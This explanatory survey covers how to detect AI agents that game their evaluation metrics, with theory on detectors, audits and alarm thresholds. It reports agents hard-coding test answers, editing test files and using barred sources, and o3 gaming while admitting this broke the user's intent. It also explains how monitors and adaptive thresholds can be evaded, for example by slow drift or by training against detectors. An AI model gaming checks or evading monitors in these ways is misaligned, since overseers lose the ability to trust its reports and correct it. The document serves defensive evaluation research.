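# Verifying the outputs of agents that may game their evaluation metrics

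## How a metric is gamed and what a checker can look at

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps. Developers and evaluators both need to judge the finished work. Developers use the judgement during training as a reward that shapes the model's later behaviour, and evaluators use it to compare models. Both need thousands of these judgements, so they mostly rely on an automatic score, such as the share of tests that a program passes or how fast the program runs.

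A score of this sort is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for the goal the task-setter cares about. An agent games the metric when it raises the score without doing the intended task. "Reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "cheating" are common names for much the same thing, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several other near-synonyms. The problem predates AI. Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law and adds that the damage depends on how much effort goes into raising the proxy, which is why capable agents make the problem worse.

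### Four ways to pass the same tests

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a program that calculates delivery charges. The program charges the wrong amount for some parcels going abroad. The metric is a suite of ten tests, each of which gives the program an order and compares the charge it returns with the correct one. The agent can read and run the tests.

The agent might find the faulty line and correct it. It might leave the fault alone and add code that recognises the ten orders in the tests and returns the expected charge for each (hard-coding). It might change the test file so that wrong charges count as right. Or it might come across the maintainers' later published fix in a place the company did not mean it to use, and paste that in. All four approaches score ten out of ten, so the score does not show which one the agent used.

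Real agents do all of this. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, searched CAISI's records of coding evaluations. They found models that had looked up newer versions of the code, disabled the test lines that compare results, and added logic that served only the tests. They sort such cases into two types. In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, as with the pasted fix. In grader gaming, the model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, as with the hard-coded answers and the edited test file.

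A checker is any procedure, automatic or human, that accepts or rejects an output. An accepted error is an output that a checker accepts although it fails the intended task. The hard-coded program is an accepted error, since customers abroad still pay the wrong charge. The pasted fix works, so it is not an error, but it is an unearned pass, meaning full credit obtained without showing the intended ability. This may not matter to a company that only needs working software, but an evaluator can't learn from the pasted fix whether the agent can debug.

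### Rules, judges and the evidence they work on

Tests in a coding task run on the final state of the code. Alibaba's Qwen team point out in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that such tests can confirm that a change passes, but not whether the agent produced it by legitimate means. A checker needs the transcript to determine this. The transcript is the record, in order, of the agent's actions, observations and messages on one attempt.

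The simplest way to use this wider record is a syntactic check, which applies a fixed rule to the form or record of the work. Such a rule might cover whether the test file changed, whether the agent contacted an outside host, or whether the work passes held-out tests, which count towards the verdict but are never shown to the agent. An intent-based check is a judgement of whether the output, and the way the agent reached it, match what the task-setter meant. A person can make that judgement, or, increasingly, an AI judge, which is a language model that reads the work and gives a verdict or a score.

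The delivery-charge example comes out differently under each check:

| What the agent did | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Rule: test files changed? | Rule: barred source used? | Evidence that settles the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the fault | Pass | Pass | No flag | No flag | Code and transcript |
| Hard-coded the answers | Pass | Usually fail | No flag | No flag | Code |
| Edited the test file | Pass | Fail if the bug remains | Flag | No flag | Record of changed files |
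| Pasted in the published fix | Pass | Pass | No flag | Flag, if the rule covers that source | Transcript |

Rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they catch only what their author thought of, and breaking one does not always mean the agent gamed the metric. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding model, accounts for this second limitation in its list of detectors. It counts weakening an existing, unprotected test as a final signal of gaming. If the agent says that the tests pass but the transcript contains no passing run, the detector reports the mismatch but does not count it as a final signal.

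*The Verification Horizon* compares tests, AI judges and human experts by cost, by how closely they capture what the user wanted, and by how hard they are to game. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. AI judges are cheap and capture more of it, but a model that keeps improving can learn to exploit them. Human experts capture it well and are hard to game, but they are too expensive to use at scale. These are broad generalisations (a badly written test suite is easy to game), but they explain why almost nobody relies on one kind of check.

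A judge's verdict also depends on what it is given to read. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a set of programming problems very similar to the delivery-charge example, in which agents could hard-code answers or edit the test files. Its AI judge received the problem statement and the agent's final solution file. These would not show edits to the tests, so a separate detector monitored the test files. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) also uses two channels, one for the submitted code and one for edits to the test files. The channels can disagree, because an agent that tampers with the tests but submits an honest solution is flagged only by the second. Gabor and colleagues found a similar case, in which Google's Gemini changed the testing script but its solution was correct even under the original script.

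More context helps the judge too. CAISI found its AI reviewers more reliable when they were also given the intended solution and told whether the attempt had succeeded. Without the intended solution, they kept flagging legitimate but unfamiliar approaches.

### How good is a detector?

Any of these checks can serve as a detector of gaming. Two numbers describe how often it is right: recall, the share of gamed outputs it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of legitimate outputs it flags.

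Suppose the company collects 1,000 runs of its agent, all with perfect scores, and careful reading shows that 20 of them were gamed. A detector flags 18 of those 20 and also 49 of the 980 honest runs. Its recall is 18/20, or 90%, and its false positive rate is 49/980, or 5%. But 49 of its 67 flags, nearly three quarters, are on honest runs. When gaming is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, so it would be a serious mistake to treat each flag as proof of gaming.

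Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose a threshold above which to flag a run. AUROC measures how well a judge separates gamed runs from legitimate ones without fixing that threshold. It is the chance that the judge scores a random gamed run above a random legitimate one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three gamed runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two legitimate runs score 0.5 and 0.2. The gamed run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The threshold still matters a great deal. At 0.6 the judge catches two of the three gamed runs and flags no legitimate ones, while at 0.3 it catches all three but also flags one of the two legitimate runs.

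Recall is the hardest of these numbers to trust, because calculating it requires knowing whether the runs that nobody flagged were honest. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 suspicious submissions by hand, spot-checked some of the others and assumed that the rest were honest. This was a reasonable way to save work, but it leaves out any gaming that every method missed, which makes recall look higher than it is. Running two methods on the same data gives some indication of how much each one misses. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, compared an AI monitor with a simple search for suspiciously high scores. Both methods found the same two cases of gaming. The monitor alone found two more and the search alone found one, but the number that both missed is unknown.

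### The usual order of checking

Most evaluators run the checks that take the fewest resources first. They apply rules, then have an AI judge score the output, and compare that score with a threshold. People read the cases that remain uncertain.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a full version of the automatic part. A fixed scan flags signs of trouble in the transcript of each passing run, such as the use of outside hosts or of the code's version history, which may contain the real fix. An AI judge then reads every transcript, flagged or not, using the flags as a guide to where to look. A second judge challenges the verdict, trying to establish a violation if the first called the pass legitimate, or testing the cited evidence if the first called it unearned. If the two judges disagree, a different model decides, and this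 changed the outcome in 7.9% of cases. Passing a doubtful case to a stronger checker or a person is called escalation.

The first reviewers in such a chain should flag too much rather than too little. CAISI started with deliberately "overzealous" AI reviewers, reasoning that people can weed out false alarms later but cannot recover a kind of behaviour that no reviewer flagged. It also combines several reviewers, which gives a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. The delivery company could use such a score to accept everything below 0.2, reject everything above 0.9 and have an engineer read the rest. Instead of fixed cut-offs like these, it could use an adaptive threshold, which moves with recent data, usually to keep the alarm rate constant and the engineer's workload predictable.

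*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization (2026)* shows these checks used together in a modest research project. Agents wrote solvers for a class of logic problems, and the researchers wanted to ensure that none had gone online or bundled in somebody else's solver. An AI model read the transcripts for evidence of network access, a script searched the agents' commands for network-related keywords, and a further AI review covered the code. People then read every run labelled as cheating and spot-checked several of the others. They discarded and reran seven of the 567 runs.

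After a person confirms a flag, someone must still decide whether the score is trustworthy. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents in conversation with users, treats these as separate questions. The score becomes untrustworthy only if the forbidden behaviour changed the final verdict, so if an agent tries something forbidden and fails, both the flag and the score stand. Determining whether the verdict changed can require an audit, a resource-intensive check that reveals whether an accepted output is correct and honestly obtained.

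### Whose intent?

"Intent" can mean what the task-setter wanted or what the agent knew it was doing, so two people may disagree about whether an agent cheated because they mean different things by "intent".

Under CAISI's definition, from Hamin and Edelman, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what an evaluation task should measure and how the evaluator built the task, and so solves it in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". The agent need not have broken a written rule, and NIST explicitly sets aside whether the model understood, or should have understood, that its solution was out of bounds. This is surely right for measurement. If the delivery-charge agent pasted in the published fix because it honestly thought that was allowed, its score still wouldn't measure its debugging, and it would beat a more scrupulous agent that did the work and failed.

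Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that ordinary searching or file access can invalidate a score even when it complies with every rule. In one of their cases, the agent had to construct an efficient sorting procedure whose best version is publicly documented. It submitted that version and received full marks, but its transcript contained no independent search for a solution. A score can be misleading even when the agent has done nothing strategic, for example if a faulty grader gives credit to an empty file.

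How far to trust an agent depends partly on whether it knew it was gaming the metric. An agent that misread its instructions needs clearer instructions. But when METR asked OpenAI's o3 whether one of its gaming plans adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it went on gaming in most runs. A company would be unwise to leave such an agent unsupervised on work that is hard to check, whatever its test scores. Luo and colleagues label an unearned pass a violation only if there is evidence of how the agent got the credit, that it acted knowingly, and that the act was relevant to the grade.

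Either sense can apply without the other. On one programming task, METR saw agents write code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking but admitted the label was debatable. By CAISI's definition, the measurement is still valid because there was no file to read, but the attempt is a reason to worry about the agent.

What an agent knew is much harder to establish than what it did. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its actions matched the user's wishes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word "cheating" without implying deceptive intent, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* supports that caution. Models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the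 cheating either. An intent-based check compares the work with the task-setter's intent, so it can avoid most of this difficulty and reach a verdict without establishing what the agent believed.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these checks in several ways, which answer different questions. Mathematical results establish what no checker can learn from a score alone and what an alarm threshold can guarantee. Experiments with planted shortcuts give unusually clear results because the researchers know where the shortcut is, but the setting is artificial. Tests on labelled transcripts compare detectors fairly, but they are only as good as the labels. Training experiments show how agents change when the check is part of their reward. Audits of recorded runs show which loopholes agents used. Attacks on benchmarks can also reveal loopholes that no agent has yet found. Studies of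 human review measure what people add and what their time costs. Reports from real use come closest to the conditions that matter, but they seldom include a reliable count of the cases everyone missed.

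## Theory: what the score alone cannot reveal

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law. Each leaves different evidence for a checker to find, and a check designed only to catch cheating will miss some of the variants.

### Goodhart's four variants and how to expose them

In the regressional variant, the score equals the true value plus random error, so whoever picks the highest score also tends to pick a large error. Suppose the delivery company has fifty agents attempt the repair and keeps the one with the best test score. If quality and luck contribute equally to the differences in score, and both follow a bell curve, the winner's real lead over the average will typically be half its apparent lead, even if no agent has gamed the tests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. A second measurement with independent errors,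 such as a fresh set of held-out tests, will expose the effect, because the winner's score will fall back towards the average.

The extremal variant occurs when a metric reaches values far outside the range in which anyone has compared it with the goal. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Faster programs are usually better engineered, but a program that suddenly runs a thousand times faster has probably skipped the calculation. A rule that flags implausible scores works well here, as long as someone then reads the flagged work, because a few of those scores are real.

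The causal variant arises when the task-setter intervenes. If a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, their results on one test predict their results on another less well. A developer who trains a model on thousands of exercises in a benchmark's format runs the same risk. Testing the same ability in an unfamiliar format can show whether it rose along with the score.

In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, another party with its own aim acts on what it knows about the metric. The usual example, which may be a legend, is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Agents that hard-code answers or edit test files are also examples. Adding tests may not help if the agent can anticipate them, so the checker also needs the transcript and the record of changed files.

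*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses ways to make a metric harder to game. A designer can keep it secret, randomise the weights of its parts, decide parts of it only after the work is finished, or combine several measures. Secrecy becomes less effective as participants infer from their rewards what counts, which is a particular worry in training, where a model may receive many thousands of rewards. Combining measures achieves little if the same trick works on all of them, just as testing pupils in more subjects does not stop them from cheating in tests.

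### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

A proxy would be safe if a better score never meant worse work. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how often that is possible. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, by their expected total reward J. A proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies A and B for which

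J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) but J_true(A) > J_true(B).

A proxy is unhackable if the set contains no pair, A and B, for which moving from A to B raises the score and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's choice of rooms is fixed, but becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. It averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true goal. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy score but nearly halves the benefit to the owner.

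Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does, or if either the proxy or the true goal gives all policies the same score.

The proof is short for agents that may choose a policy at random at the start and then keep to it. Suppose the two measures never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Then some policy is best on both and another is worst on both, and mixing these two in different proportions gives every value in between. For any third policy, one mixture equals it on the proxy and one equals it on the true goal. If these mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would score higher than the third policy on one measure and lower on the other, which contradicts the assumption. The two mixtures must therefore be the same. Since this holds for any third policy, the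 two measures rank all policies identically. A longer proof covers agents whose choices depend only on their current situation.

The theorem still applies when we consider only policies that score close to the maximum. With a finite list of policies, however, every true goal has a useful unhackable proxy. But language models sample their outputs at random, so the result for randomised policies describes them better, although no training run could reach every such policy.

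The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however unlikely training is to find it and however small the loss, so an agent will not necessarily game a hackable proxy. The theorem also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must first correlate with the true goal under some reference policy, and it is hackable if maximising it gives a worse true result than that policy did. This definition is probably closer to what a company wants to know, which is whether training made its agent worse.

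### How reward rises while correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines when training moves a model towards worse work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker gives each output a reward of 1 for acceptance or 0 for rejection, and training makes accepted outputs more likely.

Let p be the probability that the checker accepts an output, and let q, the gamed share, be the proportion of accepted outputs that are wrong. A pasted-in fix that works counts as correct, so q does not include every unearned pass. If the checker never rejects a correct output, an output is correct with probability p(1 − q).

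Suppose that during training p, the share of outputs the checker accepts, rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while q, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Out of 100 outputs, the checker accepted 50 before training, of which 45 were correct. After training it accepts 70, of which 42 are correct. Reward rises by 40%, but correctness falls from 0.45 to 0.42. In general, correctness falls whenever p times the rate at which q rises exceeds (1 − q) times the rate at which p rises.

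Moya and colleagues trace the growth of q to two forces. They assume that training follows the exact gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises average reward fastest. In that case

growth rate of log(q/(1 − q)) = p(1 − p) × [leakage + q × d²],

where d measures how far apart the parameter changes are that favour accepted errors and those that favour correct outputs.

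The term q × d², called hack bias, is never negative. Training reinforces whatever the checker accepts in proportion to how common it is, so it reinforces accepted errors more strongly as they spread.

Correctness-to-hack leakage is a side effect of learning to produce correct outputs instead of rejected ones. It is positive if the same parameter change also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. For example, a coding model that learns to pay closer attention to the expected charges in the tests may write more correct repairs but even more hard-coded ones. Leakage can also be negative, and if it outweighs hack bias, the gamed share shrinks.

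The researchers tested this in contextual bandits, simple problems where a policy makes one choice per prompt, and they knew which choices were correct. In their main set-up, leakage began at −1 and hack bias at 4q, so the two balanced at a gamed share of 25%. When the gamed share started at 10%, reward and correctness rose together. When it started at 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout the recorded period.

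The rejected outputs also mattered. Starting again from 30%, the researchers changed only the features of the rejected outputs, which altered the leakage. With leakage of +1, correctness soon began to fall, but with −3 it kept rising. So even a developer who knew both p and q could not be sure whether training would raise or lower correctness.

### Why the training record is not enough

A developer would like to notice this problem during training. Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot guarantee detection, even if it can read every prompt, output and verdict, as well as the model's parameters and gradients at every step. Their proof compares possible worlds that differ only in which accepted outputs are correct.

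Two worlds can have the same checker, even if all the outputs it accepts are correct in one world and some are wrong in the other. If both training runs start from the same model with the same random choices, the model produces the same first output, the checker returns the same verdict, and training makes the same change to the parameters. Every later step is then the same too, so the two records are identical. A monitor that relies on the record alone must therefore raise the alarm in both worlds or in neither. Its chance of detecting accepted errors equals its chance of a false alarm when there are none (Proposition 4.1).

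Knowing from another source that some accepted outputs are wrong does not reveal which ones. A world with both correct outputs and accepted errors produces the same records as a world in which those correct outputs are wrong and those errors are correct. The monitor therefore gives any particular output the same label in both worlds, and that label is right in only one. In at least one of the worlds, the monitor's probability of error is at least a half (Proposition 4.2).

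The same mirror image means that no change to training is guaranteed to fix the problem. A change that makes accepted errors rarer while preserving correct outputs has the opposite effect in the mirror world, and the two worlds cannot be told apart from the record (Proposition 4.3). This limit applies to common precautions such as keeping the model close to its starting point, which may help on a given task but cannot guarantee selective control, the researchers' term for fewer accepted errors without fewer correct outputs.

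These proofs assume a fixed checker that rejects no correct output, a fixed distribution of tasks, and a monitor with no outside knowledge of what is correct. Allowing the checker to reject some correct outputs would not help the monitor, because it only adds more possible worlds. Outside knowledge can help by ruling worlds out. In one possible world, the delivery example is reversed, so hard-coding ten answers is the right repair and correcting the calculation is wrong. Anyone who understands the request can dismiss that world after reading the code.

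The record already contains the code, but an AI judge or a human reader may escape the limit by adding an understanding of the task that connects the code to correctness. That understanding can be mistaken, and only measurement can show how often AI judges get it right. Held-out tests also add some outside knowledge, while an alarm threshold that only adapts to recent scores adds none. The propositions rule out a guarantee that holds for every conceivable standard of correctness. They don't prevent a monitor from doing well on a particular task.

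### What audits add

Moya and colleagues use audits of accepted outputs to supply the missing knowledge. Their correction estimates which parameter change would make the audited errors more likely, then changes the parameters in the opposite direction. This can also make correct outputs rarer, because the same parameters produce both. They therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows, a step called projection. Every accepted output is either correct or an error, so any reduction in accepted errors from the projected correction brings an equal gain in correct outputs.

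They prove that, under certain conditions, the gamed share at time t is at most

e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ is a lower bound on how effective it remains as the model changes, and D is an upper bound on how strongly ordinary training pushes the model towards errors. The initial gamed share decays exponentially, leaving at most D/4λκ in the long run if the conditions continue to hold. Those conditions are demanding because the audits must cover every accepted error the model might produce. In practice, a developer can audit a random sample of accepted outputs and give more weight to each error found. For example, if one output in four is audited, each error counts four times. The correction is then in the right direction on average, but a small sample can push the model the wrong way.

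The researchers then tried the correction on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code, giving a twelve-digit answer, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint earned full reward. The model had already seen examples of correct, copied and rejected answers. These are the averages on test prompts after 20 rounds of training:

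| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Accepted by the checker | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary | None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | One quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| With unprojected correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| With unprojected correction | One quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

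The checker accepts outputs from all five trained versions at almost the same rate, so its score doesn't reveal that one of them is nearly always wrong. Audits accounted for the difference in correctness, while projection mainly made learning faster. After five rounds with full auditing, the version with projection was correct on 85.0% of the prompts used to track progress, compared with 65.6% without projection, but its final correctness was no higher.

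This striking result came from a favourable setting, in which the task had one known shortcut, the audit labels were exact, and a computer could check an answer instantly. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs took about 72 audits per run, out of 320 outputs in total. That many audits would be a heavy burden if each required an engineer to read hours of an agent's work.

### Can anyone verify intent?

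An audit needs a true answer to reveal. A delivery charge has one, but a request to "make the checkout page clearer" may not.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that nobody can verify intent, only estimate it. They consider what a system should check before it allows an action by an agent that carries out transactions for people, such as renting a flat. The system can give a yes-or-no answer on whether the action stays within budget and uses only permitted tools, and can confirm that answer afterwards. It can't do the same for whether the action does what the user wanted, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe it directly. Later feedback is a poor substitute, since users may tolerate a result they never intended. They therefore want systems to report a pass or fail for the rules and a separate, explicitly uncertain estimate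 for intent.

Someone must still decide how high that estimate has to be before the action goes ahead. Setting this threshold properly would require comparing past estimates with the user's true intent, which nobody has. Bhatia and Neuman call this the calibration paradox. They do not claim to solve it, but they suggest requiring more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse.

Their argument does not depend on a more technical one in *SoK*, a review of agent security by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025). *SoK* compares predicting an agent's behaviour on arbitrary input to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no general procedure can answer. That limits what can be promised about future behaviour, but it matters much less to a checker of finished work, which examines one completed transcript and does not have to predict anything.

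Separating rules from intent is also hard. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. Rhodes asked four language models to sort such requirements into those that a fixed check can settle and those that need a judge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases but 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text. GPT-4o wrongly decided that a fixed check could settle 1% of the judgement questions in the regulatory text and 71% of those in a set of rules for an AI agent. The exact error rates are uncertain because other models supplied the reference labels. Such errors are dangerous because the system reports a pass on a question that nobody has judged.

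People who audit agents can reply to Bhatia and Neuman that a transcript is often enough to settle the matter, without access to anyone's mind. For example, no plausible reading of "fix the delivery charges" includes rewriting the tests so that wrong charges pass. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an attempted exploit only when the agent's commands show its purpose. The agent's stated reasoning can support the finding but is never required, because models reveal very different amounts of it. The benchmark records ambiguous cases separately. Shao and colleagues ask their AI judge to establish that the agent was exposed to a shortcut, used it and gained credit from it, citing the relevant places in the transcript.

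Luo and colleagues require evidence that an agent acted knowingly, unless the act is deceptive in itself. To test how well people agree on such judgements, two of them independently labelled 39 transcripts of passing runs. They agreed on 34 about whether the pass was legitimate, and on 31 when they also had to separate deliberate violations from other unearned passes. The same person was the harsher judge in every disagreement. Their automatic pipeline matched all 31 agreed verdicts, but these were presumably the easier cases. The results partly support both sides, because many cases are clear and the rest depend partly on who is judging.

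Both positions can be right because they concern different questions. Bhatia and Neuman are right that there is no definitive test of what someone privately wants, and their warning matters most when the request is vague. But a benchmark's designers can write down much of what they mean in advance, and an auditor can then show that a particular run violated what they wrote, provided the evidence is in the record. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which scores agents from the records of their runs, flagged 10 of the 11 runs that another benchmark's auditors had found to be cheating. The record of the run it missed did not include the script that prepared the training data.

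## Theory: alarm thresholds that adjust themselves

The simplest way to choose an alarm threshold is to fix it in advance. The delivery company could score a batch of honest runs, find the value that only 5% of them exceed, and use that value from then on. This works as long as new honest runs score like the old ones. If the company moves the agent to harder repairs, or switches to a newer model that writes longer code, honest scores may rise and cause more false alarms. If all scores fall instead, gamed runs will score below the threshold and go undetected.

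Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the first problem in detectors that flag images, texts or documents unlike a model's training data. Thresholds set for a 10% false positive rate produced a 19.4% rate on later, ordinary data. Training can cause the second problem. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, set thresholds at a 5% false positive rate before training, and their model learned to evade the detectors. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), one monitor failed at its original threshold after training but still separated gamed from honest text almost perfectly, so a lower threshold might have made it work again.

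### A threshold that follows the data

An adaptive threshold moves a little after every run:

next threshold = threshold + gain × (alarm − target rate).

Here "alarm" is 1 if the run's score exceeded the threshold and 0 if it did not, and the gain sets the size of the steps. With a target of 5% and a gain of 0.01, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.0095 and each quiet run lowers it by 0.0005. One alarm offsets nineteen quiet runs, so the threshold stays level only if one run in twenty raises an alarm. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a close relative of this rule to keep predictions reliable while the data change.

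Adding up all the steps shows why the rule holds the alarm rate at its target. Over T runs, the threshold's total change equals gain × (number of alarms − target rate × T), and therefore

alarm rate = target rate + total change ÷ (gain × T).

If the threshold moves by no more than 1 in total, the alarm rate is within one percentage point of the target over 10,000 runs and within a hundredth of a point over a million. The calculation requires no assumptions about the scores, so it holds even if an opponent chooses them.

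However, the rule guarantees only the number of alarms. If an agent games 20% of its runs and the alarm rate is 5%, recall cannot exceed 25%, even with a perfect judge. A steady alarm rate is therefore no evidence that gaming is rare. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) compares this mistake to taking balanced books as proof that the accountant has not stolen anything.

### How many alarms a change produces

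Atarmla derives exactly how this rule responds when scores change. Its results concern faults in general, such as a failing sensor, so applying them to gaming agents is an inference. The examples below keep the target of 5% and the gain of 0.01, and assume honest scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the delivery agent discovers a shortcut, and its suspicion scores jump by 0.5 and stay there. The threshold has to climb by 0.5 to catch up, and each extra alarm moves it by 0.01 compared with where it would otherwise have been. The jump therefore produces about

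jump ÷ gain = 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50

extra alarms in all. After that the alarm rate returns to 5%, although the agent is still using the shortcut. A fixed threshold would have gone on flagging 12.6% of runs. Atarmla checked the formula in simulations with a gain of 0.05, where jumps of 0.5 to 3 produced exactly the predicted 10 to 60 extra alarms in every repetition.

If the scores climb slowly instead, the alarm rate rises by slope ÷ gain. A climb of 0.0001 per run adds 0.0001 ÷ 0.01, or one percentage point, so the rate goes from 5% to 6% and stays there however far the scores have moved. After 10,000 runs the scores have risen by a full standard deviation, and a threshold left at its starting value would flag 26% of runs. The formula holds for slopes below gain × (1 − target rate), which is 0.0095 here. At or above that slope, the threshold cannot keep up and the alarm rate approaches 100%.

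A rise of 0.5 causes about 50 extra alarms whether it is fast or slow. A sudden rise bunches them together, so someone will probably notice. A slow rise over 5,000 runs scatters them among the 250 alarms that would have occurred anyway, which makes them hard to see. In one of Atarmla's simulations, with a target of 10%, a sudden jump of four standard deviations raised the recent alarm rate to 26%, while a slow climb of eight standard deviations never raised it above 14%.

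*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) describes a similar failure in reinforcement learning agents that are monitored for unexpected errors in their predictions. The monitors treated weak gradual drift, and drift that rose and fell periodically, as normal variation. In some fragile environments, the agent failed before any alarm went off. Slow drift is also the more worrying case for gaming during training, because training tends to make a rewarded shortcut more common gradually.

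### The blind set

A better detector cannot completely solve this. Suppose a monitor must have at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm over the whole course of any harmless drift, in either direction, at speeds up to v. Atarmla proves that the monitor then has at most a 5% chance of detecting some faults that move at up to 2v, however large they eventually become.

The proof compares two histories. In the first, the tasks get harder and honest scores rise at speed v, with no gaming. In the second, a harmless change lowers scores at speed v while gaming raises them at 2v. Scores rise at a net speed of v in both, so any monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm in either. That probability can't exceed 5% in the first history, so it can't exceed 5% in the second. Atarmla calls the faults that can go undetected in this way the blind set. Collecting more runs does not help, because the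 two histories match at every step, just as Moya and colleagues' possible worlds produce identical training records.

This is a worst case because it requires a harmless drift in the opposite direction at the right speed. A company that knows its tasks have not changed can choose to tolerate less drift, which makes its blind set smaller.

The gain of an adaptive threshold largely determines how much drift the company tolerates. If the gain is 0.01 and the company regards an alarm rate within one percentage point of the target as normal, it accepts any drift slower than 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per run. Any later check that must also treat such drift as normal can miss gaming that moves at up to 0.0002 per run. Halving the gain halves both figures, but a harmless jump of 0.5 then causes 100 extra alarms instead of 50, so no setting avoids both missed gaming and extra alarms.

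Balachandran proves a related limit that depends on how common the outliers are. Suppose the delivery agent games 2% of its runs, and those runs look exactly like the most suspicious 5% of the honest ones. Together the two groups make up 2% + (5% × 98%) = 6.9% of all runs. Without labels, the company cannot rule out that all of these runs are honest and honest scores have drifted. To keep the false positive rate at 5% in that case, it can flag no more than 5% of runs, so it catches at most 5/6.9, or 72%, of the gamed ones.

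### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration limits the false positive rate. The company scores 99 runs it knows to be honest and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest score. A new honest run from the same pool is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the false positive rate is at most 5%. This limit holds for any judge, even a useless one, because it does not depend on recall.

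Every place is equally likely if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about their scores. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robots' behaviour, explains why optimisation breaks exchangeability. Training against a checker pushes the robot towards behaviour that the checker misjudges, so later runs no longer come from the pool used for calibration. Keeping only the runs with the best scores has the same effect. The guarantee can therefore hold for a robot whose behaviour rules stay fixed but weaken for one trained against the detector. Pressure between agents can also break exchangeability, as *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows for agents that conform to one another.

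Gamed runs alone cannot break a guarantee that covers only honest runs. But training also changes how an agent does honest work, which can make the old reference runs unrepresentative of its current honest runs.

Constant recalibration is only a partial remedy, because its guarantee holds only in the long run. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) updates a threshold during an agent's training, and its guarantee requires the agent's behaviour to settle eventually. The agent could game many tasks before then.

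### A reference outside the training loop

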